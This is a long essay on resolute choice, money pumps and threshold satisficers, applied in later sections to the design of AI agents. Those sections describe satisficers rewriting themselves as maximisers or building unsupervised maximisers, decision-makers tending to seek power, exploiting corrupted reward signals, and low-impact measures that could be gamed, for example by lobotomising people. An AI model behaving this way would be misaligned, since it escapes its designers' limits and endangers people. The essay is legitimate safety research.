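The test is harder to apply when chance events fall between the commitment and the act. In the tree with the $2,500 prize, the agent likes the resolute plan best at the start. Once the 34% chance has come up, the plan gives it a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Without a commitment, it would have taken the side bet and now have $2,401, which it prefers. So the plan passes the test when the agent commits but fails it when the agent acts. This is also a difficulty for McClennen, who, as Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of her book on the self, wants plans that the agent can defend both when it makes them and when it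 carries them out. The plan in Jaffray's urn example meets that standard, but the plan in McClennen's own tree seems not to.

Gustafsson, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, answers that Gauthier compares the wrong things. At the last step the candidate is choosing between two jobs, no longer between having a plan and not having one, and they prefer the job they planned to refuse. Keeping to the plan served their ends when they made it, but no longer does.

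Wlodek Rabinowicz takes a position between the two in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). He describes a money pump that foresight can't stop, because the exploiter keeps making offers, and he questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. He accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action and not to a whole course of action.

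### Whether a useful intention justifies the act

Kavka's toxin puzzle is the hardest case for Gauthier. A billionaire pays $1 million for the intention to drink a toxin that causes a day of illness, and by the afternoon, when the agent is due to drink it, the agent has already received or lost the money. Drinking easily passes Gauthier's test, since a day of illness with $1 million is better than good health without it. An intention is usually useful only because it leads to a useful act, but here the intention earns the money and drinking only makes the agent ill.

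Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, examines the view that if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it is also rational to drink it. On this view, a person can form the intention after all, because they will have a good reason to drink in the afternoon. Levy rejects two arguments for the view. The first treats the intention as a promise to oneself, and Levy replies that intending to do something isn't making such a promise. The second is Gauthier's argument from rational self-interest.

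Someone convinced by Gauthier will presumably form the intention and collect the money, while someone convinced by Levy probably won't. The money is a reason to want to believe Gauthier, but it isn't evidence that he is right, just as the billionaire's offering to pay people to believe that the moon is hollow wouldn't be evidence that it is.

The toxin puzzle may threaten the satisficer less than it seems to. In version A, the plan is worth 11 only because the agent actually takes the 20 when heads comes up. Nobody rewards the agent for intending to take it. So Levy can be right about the toxin without showing anything wrong with carrying out the plan.

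The plan may also matter less than Gauthier thinks. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays for Gauthier, describes an objection by Claire Finkelstein. On her reading, Gauthier lets a person override a present preference only if they have already formed a resolute disposition. But someone facing an unforeseen temptation can surely resist it just because they will regret giving in. If so, the regret justifies resisting, and the person needs no earlier plan. This works for the self-torturer, who will one day regret the high settings, but not for a satisficer after heads, which would be content with the 10 and have nothing to regret.

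### Changing the preference or removing the choice

An agent that revises its preferences to fit its plan never acts against them. Gustafsson's main complaint is that this concedes the money-pump argument, because having to replace preferences to avoid a pump suggests that the original ones were irrational. He therefore isn't troubled by evidence that people don't let themselves be pumped indefinitely, since people who change their preferences to escape have given up the ones the argument criticizes.

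Revising preferences also changes the decision problem. If the candidate can turn down the dean's first offer with or without revising their preferences, those are two different options, and a complete decision tree has to show both. Revision can then have a price, and if that price is high enough, the candidate will not revise and will face the original pump again.

A defender might say that people often have no settled preference until they face a choice, so they are forming a preference then rather than revising one. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank the options if one were to compare them, so someone who hasn't yet compared them can already have a preference.

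Gustafsson distinguishes money pumps from money-pump arguments, and he objects that an agent who revises its preferences avoids the pump by conceding the argument. This objection matters less to a designer than to a philosopher. A designer who wants a satisficer to take the 2 on tails may not care about the concession, as long as the agent takes the 2. But such an agent would rewrite its preferences whenever it adopted a plan, and the designer would need to know what else changes when it does.

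The constraint version has the same trouble with the decision tree, because losing the ability to deviate is also a further option that can have drawbacks. Odysseus could sail past the sirens tied to the mast or untied, and those are different options. Gustafsson adds that this version gets human planning wrong, since people who have made a plan can still break it, even if they never do. Software might be different, because a program could perhaps delete the code that would let it reconsider. But that is a form of binding, which a sophisticated chooser can also use. McClennen argued for resolute choice on the grounds that a resolute agent avoids the losses that binding can involve.

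### Making steadfastness part of the goal

McClennen later suggested that a resolute agent has a second-order preference for steadfastness. Gustafsson, following the philosopher Katie Steele, objects that expected utility theory is about an agent's overall preferences. If the agent cares about honouring its commitments, those preferences should already include this, so there is no need for a second level.

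In the fine-grained version, keeping to the plan is part of the outcome. Gustafsson accepts that this can remove the inconsistency, but he thinks it irrational to care about keeping to a plan for its own sake. The reasons for adopting the plan may no longer hold, and having adopted it isn't a further reason to follow it. He says the same of an agent that simply hates being pumped. By the time it faces the last trade, it has already lost the chance to keep its original holding for free, so minding that loss means minding a sunk cost.

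A candidate facing the Upfront Money Pump might object that they have no sunk costs when the dean makes the first offer. Gustafsson answers by working backwards. If the candidate turns that offer down, nobody can pump them any more, so a dislike of being pumped gives them no reason to choose differently at the later steps. They would take the associate post, as before. They can foresee this at the start, so they should already treat the free professorship as lost.

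The standard example on the other side is Machina's mother, who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. She is indifferent before the toss, but once the coin has favoured one child, she prefers that child to have the treat. Her preference seems both reasonable and dependent on a branch that chance has ruled out. Gustafsson replies that Machina has misdescribed the outcomes, because a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from the same child getting it unfairly. Once the descriptions include fairness, the mother is choosing between two outcomes that are still open to her, and her preference no longer depends on the other branch.

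In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain a mother's preference for tossing a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. They think a half chance of something good can be worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. If the treat is worth 1 to each child and a half chance of it is worth 0.6, tossing the coin is worth 1.2, while giving it to one child outright is worth only 1. They argue that someone who values chances this way need not be dynamically inconsistent. They don't take a side on whether to add chances to the descriptions of outcomes or to give up the principle the mother seems to violate.

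Redescribing outcomes can reconcile many preferences with the requirements of rationality, perhaps too many. Thornley, a philosopher who commented on *On The Independence Axiom*, used it to defend independence. He argued that people with the usual Allais preferences may expect to feel worse about winning nothing when they could have had a sure prize. Winning nothing and being disappointed is a different outcome from just winning nothing, so their preferences don't violate the axiom. The post's author replied that if such redescriptions are always allowed, no behaviour could ever violate it. The philosopher John Broome argues for limits on what an agent can rationally care about, since otherwise the requirements of rationality would rule nothing out. Gustafsson accepts such limits, and his case against the fine-grained version depends on them. He has to say that the mother can rationally care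 about fairness but that an agent cannot rationally care about keeping to its plan.

A designer could build the fine-grained version without settling that dispute. Suppose the agent gets 11 extra points for finishing the plan it adopted, and the designer raises the threshold from 10 to 21 so that the bonus doesn't make bad plans acceptable. After tails, the planned 2 counts as 13 and the gamble as 12. Both are below 21, so an agent that maximises when no option meets the threshold takes the 2. After heads, the planned 20 counts as 31 and the 10 gets no bonus, so the agent takes the 20. The agent now does what the designer wanted in both versions of the coin example. But it does care about its plan for its own sake, so it would also turn down a sure 12 that unexpectedly became available after tails.

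### Keeping to the plan when nothing favours leaving it

Under the conservative rule, an agent should follow its plan unless it prefers not to. This helps agents whose preferences don't settle whether to follow the plan, but not the candidate, who prefers the assistant post when the dean makes the last offer.

Some agents have options they can't rank, which violates the axiom of completeness. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to either. They might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg. They end up with the egg they started with and a dollar less, though their preferences didn't require either swap. Someone who had planned to keep the egg and the dollar and followed the conservative rule would have refused the first swap.

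Gustafsson finds nothing irrational about acting against such a plan. The agent passed over the plan that ends with the worse egg only because a better plan was available, and that reason disappears once the better plan is no longer available. The same argument applies to version A. The satisficer planned to take the 20 because it needed to make up for the 2 on tails. After heads, tails can no longer happen, so that reason no longer applies, and taking the 10 looks as rational as taking the 20.

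This is a good argument against making the conservative rule a requirement of rationality, but it doesn't show that keeping to the plan is a mistake. If both options are permissible, the agent may choose by following its plan, as it might choose by tossing a coin. Gustafsson accepts that the rule itself doesn't violate separability. It does so only as a requirement, because it would then forbid an option after heads that is permissible when the same choice is offered on its own. He also notes that Rabinowicz, who proposed the rule, mainly stressed that an agent can rationally expect to follow it. For a satisficer in version A, that expectation is enough to value the plan at 11.

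A satisficer can be resolute in version A without acting against any preference. Version B needs one of the other versions, unless the agent's preferences after tails differ from those the critics assume.

### What counts as doing well

Gustafsson's first objection assumes that an agent's ends are whatever it prefers among the options still open to it. Johanna Thoma questions that assumption in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). Instrumental rationality means taking the best means to one's ends, so we can't call an agent irrational until we say which of its attitudes set those ends.

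Thoma discusses an agent called Frieda, who has the usual Allais preferences. If Frieda's ends at each moment are set by her preferences over the gambles still open to her, she is right to reconsider along the way. She will then drop her original plan, but there is nothing wrong with that, because the plan served ends she no longer has. If her ends are instead set by her preferences over the whole gambles she faced at the start, including the branches that chance has ruled out, she should keep to the plan and is not at fault for doing so. Hammond's argument works only if she has to meet both standards at once, and Thoma sees no reason why she should.

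Both answers allow an agent to want gambles for their own sake, so, as Thoma points out, someone with a strong enough liking for certainty could rationally choose a sure result that is worse than the alternative whatever happens. Ruling this out requires the third answer, that only attitudes to final outcomes set the agent's ends. A costly commitment is then a failing, because Frieda could have had a better outcome in every case. But her preferences over gambles are now only a guide to good outcomes, and she can avoid the loss without giving them up. On all three answers, instrumental rationality permits more than expected utility theory does. Buchak also ties reasons for choosing a gamble to outcomes, holding that one gamble can be rationally preferable to another only if it is better in some possible state of the world. Her agents can still care about how the outcomes of a gamble combine.

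In an earlier thesis, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), Thoma applied the same idea to temptation. If an agent's basic desires set its ends, its preferences at a given moment can misrepresent those ends. It may then be rational to act against a preference simply because the preference is a poor guide to them.

For the threshold satisficer, the three answers correspond to three readings of its threshold. If the designer wants every gamble the agent faces to be worth at least 10, the agent should gamble after tails. If the designer wants the task as a whole to be worth at least 10, the 2 is good enough. If only final outcomes matter, the agent has to weigh a sure 2 against a 12% chance of a satisfactory result and an 88% chance of nothing, and its attitudes to those outcomes don't determine which to choose. Philosophers can argue about which reading captures a human agent's real ends, but a designer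 can choose one. A designer who set the threshold for the whole task therefore has a good answer to the charge that taking the 2 defeats the agent's ends.

In her thesis, Thoma also argues that the core requirements of expected utility theory do apply to agents that want their choices to be stable over time and across contexts. A resolute satisficer's choices aren't stable across contexts, because it takes the 2 as part of its plan but gambles if someone offers it the same choice on its own. This is a risk for such a designer, since an agent that cared about that kind of stability would have a reason to stop being a satisficer.

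### Preferences over whole trajectories

Thornley raised Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice against *On The Independence Axiom* in 2026. He summarised them as a dilemma: when the time comes to follow the plan, a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or has changed them, and changing them does not defend the original preferences. The paper's author called the dilemma powerful but claimed that some agents escape it.

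His example comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme in which an agent tries to maximise the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Suppose a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and each time heads adds 50% to the stake and tails takes away 40%. The average gain per toss is 5%. But one head and one tail turn 100 into 90, so someone who stakes everything on every toss will almost certainly end up with next to nothing. An agent that cares about long-run growth stakes less. According to the author, its preference concerns the whole trajectory and never changes, so the agent neither acts against its preferences nor revises them. It seems to do either only if one assumes that its real preferences at each point concern just what lies ahead.

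Other commenters doubted that the example fits. One argued that an agent maximising the expected logarithm of its final wealth would make the same choices, and such an agent satisfies independence. The author replied that the two differ when gains and losses add instead of multiply, because the growth agent then becomes indifferent to risk while the logarithmic one stays cautious. The commenter wasn't persuaded. Another commenter pointed out that any dynamically consistent agent sticks to its plan, including one that maximises expected utility. To show that the growth agent is different, the author would need a situation in which it keeps to its plan even though it would favour leaving if it evaluated its options afresh.

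In Version B, a satisficer that applies its threshold to the whole plan, as Machina's agents would, still finds both the 2 and the gamble acceptable after tails. It can therefore take the 2 without acting against its preferences or changing them, so the dilemma fails here. The conservative rule can settle the tie.

Gustafsson can still ask why an agent should care, after the coin lands tails, about a 20 it can no longer win. Machina would answer that the risk the agent has borne still matters. Thoma finds this view implausible as an account of what people want, though she doesn't think it can be refuted on instrumental grounds. The view is easier to defend for a satisficer whose designer set a target for the whole task. The 20 matters after tails because the target was an average over both branches, and the designer accepted a bad result on one of them.

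### What is rational and what is stable

Philosophers writing about money pumps mostly ask what rationality requires or permits, but someone who has to rely on an artificial agent also needs to know what it will do. The agent might stay resolute even if Gustafsson is right that rationality never requires resoluteness, or it might drift away from a plan that it would be perfectly rational to keep.

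Discussions of AI safety often run together what rationality requires and how advanced systems will behave. A common argument holds that these systems will behave like expected utility maximisers because anything else leaves them open to exploitation. If so, a satisficer would be at best a passing stage, however well it kept to its plans. In 2023 Thornley argued that money pumps don't support this prediction. An agent that can't rank some of its options can adopt a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the policy never makes it act against a preference, and no money pump that relies on unranked options can exploit it. A capable agent has good reason to follow this policy whether or not rationality requires it, which is enough to undermine the prediction.

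In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects, against Thornley, that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to predict how a system will behave. But he rejects the wider argument, because nobody has found a true money pump for the axiom of continuity and because he doubts that capable systems will become fully unexploitable. Company boards face fierce competition but still decide by majority vote, which can give them cyclic preferences like those of the dean's candidate. Presumably the cycles rarely do them much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

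Bales expects something similar of advanced AI. A flaw in an agent's preferences matters only if someone knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it, and a swindler can usually find an easier method, such as lying. Removing every such flaw would also take effort that developers could spend on improving the system in other ways, and computing expected utilities in full detail is intractable. A system that trains its own successor may even have a reason to leave the flaws in. For example, it may prefer C to A, while a successor with tidier preferences would spend resources to get A instead of C. Bales concludes that competitive pressure will push systems towards being unexploitable, mostly in the situations they are likely to meet, though perhaps not very far.

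That pressure won't always match what the agent itself counts as a loss. A satisficer that lets someone swap its 20 for 10 has lost nothing by its own standard, so a money-pump argument can't show that it is irrational. A developer who compares systems by how much they earn will still count the missing 10 points as a loss. The developer may also select against a satisficer that takes the 2 on tails, because it averages 11 while one that gambles averages 16, even if Thoma is right that taking the 2 is perfectly rational.

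## How much resoluteness a threshold satisficer needs

In the coin example, the agent misses the threshold in version A and takes drastic action in version B. A rule for settling ties is enough to prevent the first failure. To prevent the second, the agent must sometimes act against a strict preference, or judge its options in a way that stops the preference from arising.

### Ties instead of reversals

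People reverse a preference when they prefer A to B but prefer B to A once each is mixed with C. A threshold satisficer never does this. Suppose one that maximises when it is short of the threshold strictly prefers A to B. Then A has the higher expected value. If each is mixed with C, so that the agent gets A or B with probability p, the mixture containing A still has the higher expected value, by p times the original difference. The agent may be indifferent between the mixtures, because both may reach the threshold of 10, but it can't prefer the one containing B.

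Mixing can therefore turn a preference into indifference, as in version B, or indifference into a preference, as in version A, but it can't reverse a preference. The argument requires only that the agent never prefers a lower expected value to a higher one, so it also covers a cruder satisficer that regards everything below the threshold as equally bad.

The standard money pump for independence works only if the agent's strict preference reverses. *On The Independence Axiom* gives a simple version, in which the exploiter charges the agent to switch from A to B before a coin lands and charges it again to switch back afterwards. The agent pays both times only if it strictly prefers switching to B before the coin lands and strictly prefers switching back to A afterwards. Gustafsson's version, which works on agents with foresight, needs the same pair of preferences.

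Gustafsson extends the argument to agents like the satisficer by trying to show that their indifference leads to a preference reversal. In version B, the agent strictly prefers the gamble to 2 but is indifferent between them once each is mixed with 20. Gustafsson would make the gamble slightly worse, so that the agent likes it less than before but still more than 2. He then assumes that an agent that minds a certain loss also minds a mere chance of it. If so, the agent likes the mixture with the worsened gamble less than the mixture with the original one, and therefore less than the mixture with 2, which reverses its preference between the worsened gamble and 2 on their own.

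The satisficer doesn't fit this assumption. It objects to a change in the gamble only if the gamble's expected value falls below 10. Suppose that value falls by 3 points, from 12 to 9. An even chance of the worsened gamble or 20 is worth 14.5, which is still acceptable, so the agent remains indifferent and no reversal appears.

For version A, Gustafsson needs a different premise, that an agent always prefers to avoid a sure loss of something it cares about. Suppose the plan worth 11 loses 1.5 points whatever happens, so that it pays 18.5 or 0.5 and is worth 9.5. The agent likes the reduced plan less than the original but more than the plan worth 6. If it also preferred 20 to 18.5, as the premise requires, it should prefer 10 to 18.5, since it ranks 10 level with 20, and a reversal would follow. But the satisficer doesn't prefer 20 to 18.5, because 20, 18.5 and 10 are all good enough for it.

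Gustafsson regards both premises as requirements of rationality, and he notes that even Buchak, who defends Allais preferences, accepts a stronger form of the first. He could therefore still call the satisficer irrational, but he would be objecting to its indifference to small losses, which a designer chose deliberately. He could no longer say that this indifference forces it into a money pump.

An exploiter can still profit from the way the agent settles ties. In version A, for example, the agent would give up 1.5 points to bind itself. Teddy Seidenfeld's argument for independence also depends on ties. According to Rabinowicz's *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Seidenfeld assumed that swapping one option for an equally good one at a later choice never makes an acceptable plan unacceptable. Version A is a counterexample, because replacing the 20 with the 10 lowers the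 plan's expected value from 11 to 6. Whether the satisficer meets its threshold therefore depends on how it settles ties.

### Why the conservative rule secures the threshold

Under the conservative rule, which Gustafsson traces to Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), the agent leaves its plan only if it strictly prefers to. If it leaves, the continuation it switches to becomes its new plan, and the rule applies to that plan as well.

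If an agent adopts a plan worth at least 10 and follows this rule, its behavior will also be worth at least 10, judged from the start. It can strictly prefer to leave the plan only if the rest of the plan is worth less than 10 and some other continuation is worth more. Each departure therefore raises the expected value of what remains. If the agent had a probability r of reaching the point of departure, and leaving adds d to the value of what remains, the whole plan gains r × d.

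An agent might depart several times, so a full proof works backwards from the end:

1. After the last choice, the agent has nothing left to change, so what it gets is worth exactly what its plan says.
2. Now take an earlier chance event, and suppose that on every branch the agent's actual behaviour is worth at least as much as its plan for that branch. Averaging over the branches, with the same probabilities on both sides, preserves the inequality.
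3. At an earlier choice, the agent either keeps its plan or switches to one worth more. In both cases its later behaviour is worth at least as much as the plan it now holds, and so at least as much as the plan it arrived with.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 back to the start shows that the agent's behaviour is worth at least as much as the plan it first adopted.

In version A, the agent has adopted the plan "20 on heads, 2 on tails". After heads, the planned 20 is above the threshold, so the agent has no strict preference for the 10 and takes the 20. The overall expected value is 11, as planned. In version B, the agent also takes the 20 after heads. After tails, the planned 2 is below the threshold and the gamble is worth 12, so the agent leaves the plan. This adds 10 with a one-in-two chance, which raises the overall expected value by 5 to 16. If the gamble is worth only 9, an agent that maximises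 when the planned option is below the threshold still leaves the plan, and the overall expected value is 14.5.

The rule also works for Sally the Satisficer, who rewrote herself as a maximiser because she expected to accept 9 paperclips when she could have waited for 10. Her plan to turn down the 9 is worth 9 at the start, which meets her threshold. If she wins the toss, both the 9 and the planned 10 are good enough, so she has no strict preference for leaving the plan. She therefore waits for the 10 and has no reason to rewrite herself.

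The agent doesn't need to foresee its own departures from its plan. If it evaluates the plan as though it would follow it to the end, its only mistake is to underestimate the value of its future behaviour. Foresight does no harm, though. Rabinowicz argued, against McClennen and Machina among others, that foresight and resoluteness are compatible.

Without the conservative rule, the agent can lose at most the surplus on branches where its planned continuation is worth more than the threshold. Swapping a continuation worth 20 for one that only just meets the threshold of 10 loses 10, and the agent has a one-in-two chance of reaching that choice, so the plan's expected value falls by 5. An agent that always picked the highest of several acceptable options would also keep the surplus, but it would then be a maximiser. Under the conservative rule, the agent keeps the surplus just by remembering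 its plan, without comparing any values above the threshold.

The proof depends on assumptions that can fail. First, the probabilities must stay fixed, apart from ordinary updating on what has happened. If the agent comes to think that tails had a 60% chance all along, "20 on heads, 2 on tails" is worth 9.2 under its new estimate, and the guarantee holds only under the old estimate. Second, the payoffs on one branch must not depend on what the agent does, or would do, on another. That excludes cases with predictors, where departing from the plan on tails could make the agent lose its prize on heads.

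Finally, the proof requires that the agent strictly prefer one option to another only when the first has a higher expected value. It therefore doesn't cover an agent whose target also has an upper limit, since that agent can strictly prefer an option with a lower expected value. The threshold can change along the way, however, because the proof never uses its level after the start.

### Holding back when luck is bad

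The table shows what the agent achieves from the start if it adopts "20 on heads, 2 on tails" and then follows one of three rules.

| Rule after the toss | Version A | Version B | Gambles on tails in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle ties at random | 8.5 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Conservative rule | 11 | 16 | Yes |
| Full resoluteness | 11 | 11 | No |

In version B, all three rules meet the threshold. Even if an agent always took the 10 after heads, its behaviour would be worth 11, because the gamble makes up for the loss. Full resoluteness is no more certain to reach 10 than the conservative rule and achieves less, but it has the advantage that the agent doesn't gamble.

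Under the conservative rule, the agent in version B behaves exactly like a maximiser. It takes the 20 on heads and gambles on tails, which is the best of the four plans. It had adopted a more modest plan but dropped the modest part as soon as that part looked inadequate.

The problem extends beyond coins. Good news raises the expected value of the rest of a plan and bad news lowers it, and these changes average out to zero. If a plan's expected value is exactly 10 at the start and news can change that value, some possible news must take it below 10. On a long task, an agent that starts barely above its threshold will often find its expected value slightly below it. Each time, it will strictly prefer anything that brings the expected value back up to the threshold, including drastic actions that were not in its plan, so a modest threshold restrains it only while things go well.

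One of Armstrong's readers thought a satisficer would avoid this by preferring options that are sure to keep it above the threshold. Armstrong answered in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer has no such motive, since an option that brings its expected value up to the threshold already satisfies it. He had tried and failed to design an agent that keeps satisficing. If the agent must never let its expected value fall below the threshold, it can reach the threshold and then blind itself or switch itself off, because it then can't learn anything that would lower its expected value.

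To hold back on tails, the agent must either act against its preference or judge the whole plan, as Machina's agents do. How hard it is to make the agent act against its preference depends on which of the six versions of resoluteness the designer can build. The proof shows that the threshold gives no reason to attempt this, so a designer who does must think that drastic action does harm that the agent's scale leaves out.

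### Becoming a maximiser, or building one

Full resoluteness helps only if the agent adopted a good plan, and some of the plans that meet the threshold are dangerous.

Armstrong's argument about maximisers shows why a satisficer can be dangerous. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected value, whereas a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So unless other agents punish maximisers, having a maximiser at work has at least as much expected value as having a satisficer with the same scale. If a satisficer has a strategy that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to the maximiser. When the strategy is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, rewriting is the simpler way to meet the threshold.

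A reader objected that a satisficer with good enough prospects would be content to stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would also satisfy it. Together these points suggest that the post's title is too strong, since a satisficer with good prospects doesn't mind becoming a maximiser but doesn't want to become one. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction in *Reflective stability*. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because it approves of building another satisficer, but it isn't reflectively stable, since it may also approve of building a maximiser.

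Preventing an agent from changing its own code doesn't solve the problem. Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that the agent could build a separate maximiser to gather resources, and that this maximiser might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had met its threshold. The wiki page *Mild optimization* adds that a satisficer can start maximising through a much smaller change than building a new agent. At many steps in its reasoning, a program can take the highest-ranking solution as easily as a random good one, and a satisficer's criterion allows either.

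A fully resolute agent carries out the plan it has adopted, whether or not that plan includes rewriting itself. If it has adopted "20 on heads, 2 on tails", it won't rewrite itself later, even after tails. If it has adopted "rewrite myself as a maximiser before the toss", which is worth 16 in version B, it will rewrite itself. An agent with the conservative rule has no reason to rewrite itself after heads, but after tails it strictly prefers to if rewriting would get it the gamble instead of the 2.

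Armstrong also concluded from Sally's case that a satisficer able to settle its whole strategy in advance would often behave like a maximiser. A reader replied that when several strategies meet its threshold, such an agent can still choose among them using its original rule for ties. The numbers support this reply, since Sally has to wait for the 10 only because no other plan reaches 9. If the losing prize were 9 paperclips instead of 8, accepting the first offer would be worth 9 and waiting would be worth 9.5, so she could do either.

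The agent's indifference between passing plans also allows a trader to profit. Before the agent adopts a plan, the trader can offer to take 1 point from every outcome of "20 on heads, 2 on tails". The resulting plan pays 19 or 1 and is worth exactly 10, so the agent may accept. Once it had adopted the original plan, it would refuse, because under the conservative rule it refuses any swap it doesn't strictly prefer. The trader can take no more than 1 point in total, since any further loss would put the plan below the threshold.

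By its own standard the agent has lost nothing, but it no longer has a margin for error. If the true chance of heads is 49%, the original plan is still worth 10.82, while the plan the trader leaves the agent with is worth 9.82.

### Choosing the first plan at random

A designer must therefore add a rule for choosing among the plans that pass. The simplest rule is to pick one at random. Dima and colleagues regard this as a safety measure in its own right, because an adequate action chosen at random is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

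*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes the idea more precise for an agent that can't trust its reward signal. The agent explores, lists the states whose observed reward reaches a set level, picks one uniformly at random and stays there. The paper proves a bound on how much the agent can lose by doing this. A maximiser would head for the state with the highest observed reward, which may be high only because the signal is faulty. Randomising helps because the faulty states tend to be the ones an optimising agent prefers, and would achieve nothing if those states were scattered at random.

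But random choice doesn't favour restraint. A uniform draw from the three passing plans in version B picks a plan that includes the gamble two times out of three. The odds also depend on how the designer counts plans. If the gamble came in ten slightly different forms, 20 of the 21 passing plans would include it.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that something like this happens in general. They use a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and eats a cherry, or he survives and eats an apple. If he picks an ending at random, he survives two times out of three. If he maximises, each set of values that makes death the best ending can be turned into two sets that make survival best, by swapping death's value with either the cherry's or the apple's.

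"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" calls a decision procedure retargetable if, whenever one of its settings leads to an outcome in a small set, changing that setting can redirect it to a larger set. The paper proves that if n different changes always do this, and never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Since an agent that survives or gains resources usually has more outcomes open to it, the paper concludes that many kinds of decision-maker tend to seek power, including ones that don't maximise. The result concerns proportions of settings, so a particular satisficer may be an exception, but a designer can't assume that a plan picked at random from those that meet the threshold will avoid seeking power.

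### Quantilization

A quantilizer also chooses at random, but from a distribution that the designer trusts. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the designer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from, for example, the top 10%, in proportion to their base probabilities.

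Quantilizing limits the harm from anything the agent's scale leaves out. Drawing from the top 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the agent acted on that distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is a hundred. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, reports Taylor's result that if the designer caps how much more likely any action may become, quantilizing achieves the most expected utility possible under that cap.

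Suppose that in version B, careful people would adopt "20 on heads, 2 on tails" 75% of the time, "10 on heads, 2 on tails" 20% of the time, and "20 on heads, gamble on tails" 5% of the time. They would never adopt the fourth plan.

| How the agent draws its plan | Chance of the gambling plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan that reaches 10 | 6.25% | 11.3 |
| Top 50% | 10% | 11.5 |
| Top 10% | 50% | 13.5 |
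| Top 5% | 100% | 16 |

The first row combines the threshold with the base distribution. Since plans with 80% of the base probability pass the threshold, no plan becomes more than 1.25 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This is the mildest draw in the table, but it depends on the threshold being modest. With a threshold of 12, only the gambling plan would pass, so the agent would be certain to adopt it.

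*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns of the temptation in the last column. Narrowing the draw seems to keep improving performance, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. The paper also asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. MIRI's summary concedes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

A quantilizer is less likely than a plain satisficer to hand its decisions to a maximiser. If the base distribution gives that step a low probability, the agent will rarely choose it, however well it would score. *Embedded Agency* points out that this doesn't give the agent a reason to remain a quantilizer. Nothing in the method specifically favours keeping it when the agent improves itself or builds a successor.

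Quantilizers also perform poorly in repeated games, and repeated sampling may be one reason. An agent that draws afresh from the top 10% at each of three steps can make a harmful sequence a thousand times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If the agent draws one complete plan and keeps to it, the sequence can be at most ten times as likely. Resoluteness can therefore preserve quantilization's limit on how much more likely harm becomes.

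### Ranking plans by their side effects

Another approach is to choose the passing plan that disturbs the world least. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong asked what such an agent would look like. One reply suggested that it should consider plans in order of effort and side effects and take the first that is good enough. To get the right amount of light in a room, it would consider the curtains early, a satellite that blocks the sun much later, and a mission to destroy the sun almost never. In version B, if the gamble ranks as drastic, this agent adopts "20 on heads, 2 on tails" without leaving the choice of plan to chance.

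Effort alone would be a poor guide. Armstrong argued that becoming a maximiser can be the easy way to succeed, so a list ordered by effort might put it near the top. The designer also needs a measure of side effects. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) look for a general definition of low impact that would stop even a very powerful AI from changing the world extensively, whatever its goal.

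Dima and colleagues propose two narrower measures. The first is how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings from a given position, whether through an internal failure or on purpose. The second is how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what people do in similar tasks. They advise against minimising either measure outright, and instead make the agent less likely to take actions that score badly. One reason for this, given in *Mild optimization*, is that an agent trying as hard as it can to reduce its impact will search through strange extremes and may find a flaw in the measure.

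Such flaws are hard to rule out. In *Creating a satisficer* (2015), Armstrong proposed a test that doesn't require a list of things to protect. A satisficer passes if it makes almost no difference to how well other agents could pursue their own goals, across a wide range of possible goals. Taylor objected that if none of those goals involved anything like human minds, the satisficer could lobotomise everyone and still pass. Armstrong replied that this would make a large difference to the other agents, because people who can't resist are easier to exploit. Taylor then suggested that the satisficer could hand the world to an agent with a randomly chosen goal, and set the odds so that nearly every goal did as well on average as before. Most of those goals would not be close to human values.

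Even a perfect measure would govern only the agent's choice of a first plan, unless the agent also kept to that plan. In version B with the base distribution above, people would end up gambling 2.5% of the time. A fully resolute agent that draws from the passing plans would do so about 3% of the time. If it followed the conservative rule instead, it would gamble whenever the coin landed tails, which is 50% of the time, whichever plan it had drawn. The agent that works through its options in order of side effects has the same problem. If it starts the list again after tails, it considers the sure 2 first, finds it isn't good enough, and goes on to the gamble.

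## Carrying the plan through time by giving each branch its own target

A designer who wants an agent to keep its threshold could have it compare all its plans at the start, adopt one worth at least 10 and never reconsider. This is easy with the four plans of version B, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of rounds. Suppose a task has ten rounds. In each round, the agent chooses between two actions, and chance then produces one of two results. A plan must specify one action for the first round, two for the second (one for each result of the first), four for the third, and so on. That makes 1,023 decisions with two options each, and so 2^1023 plans, a number with 308 digits. Jaffray warns that comparing all plans can be intractable even in medium-sized problems.

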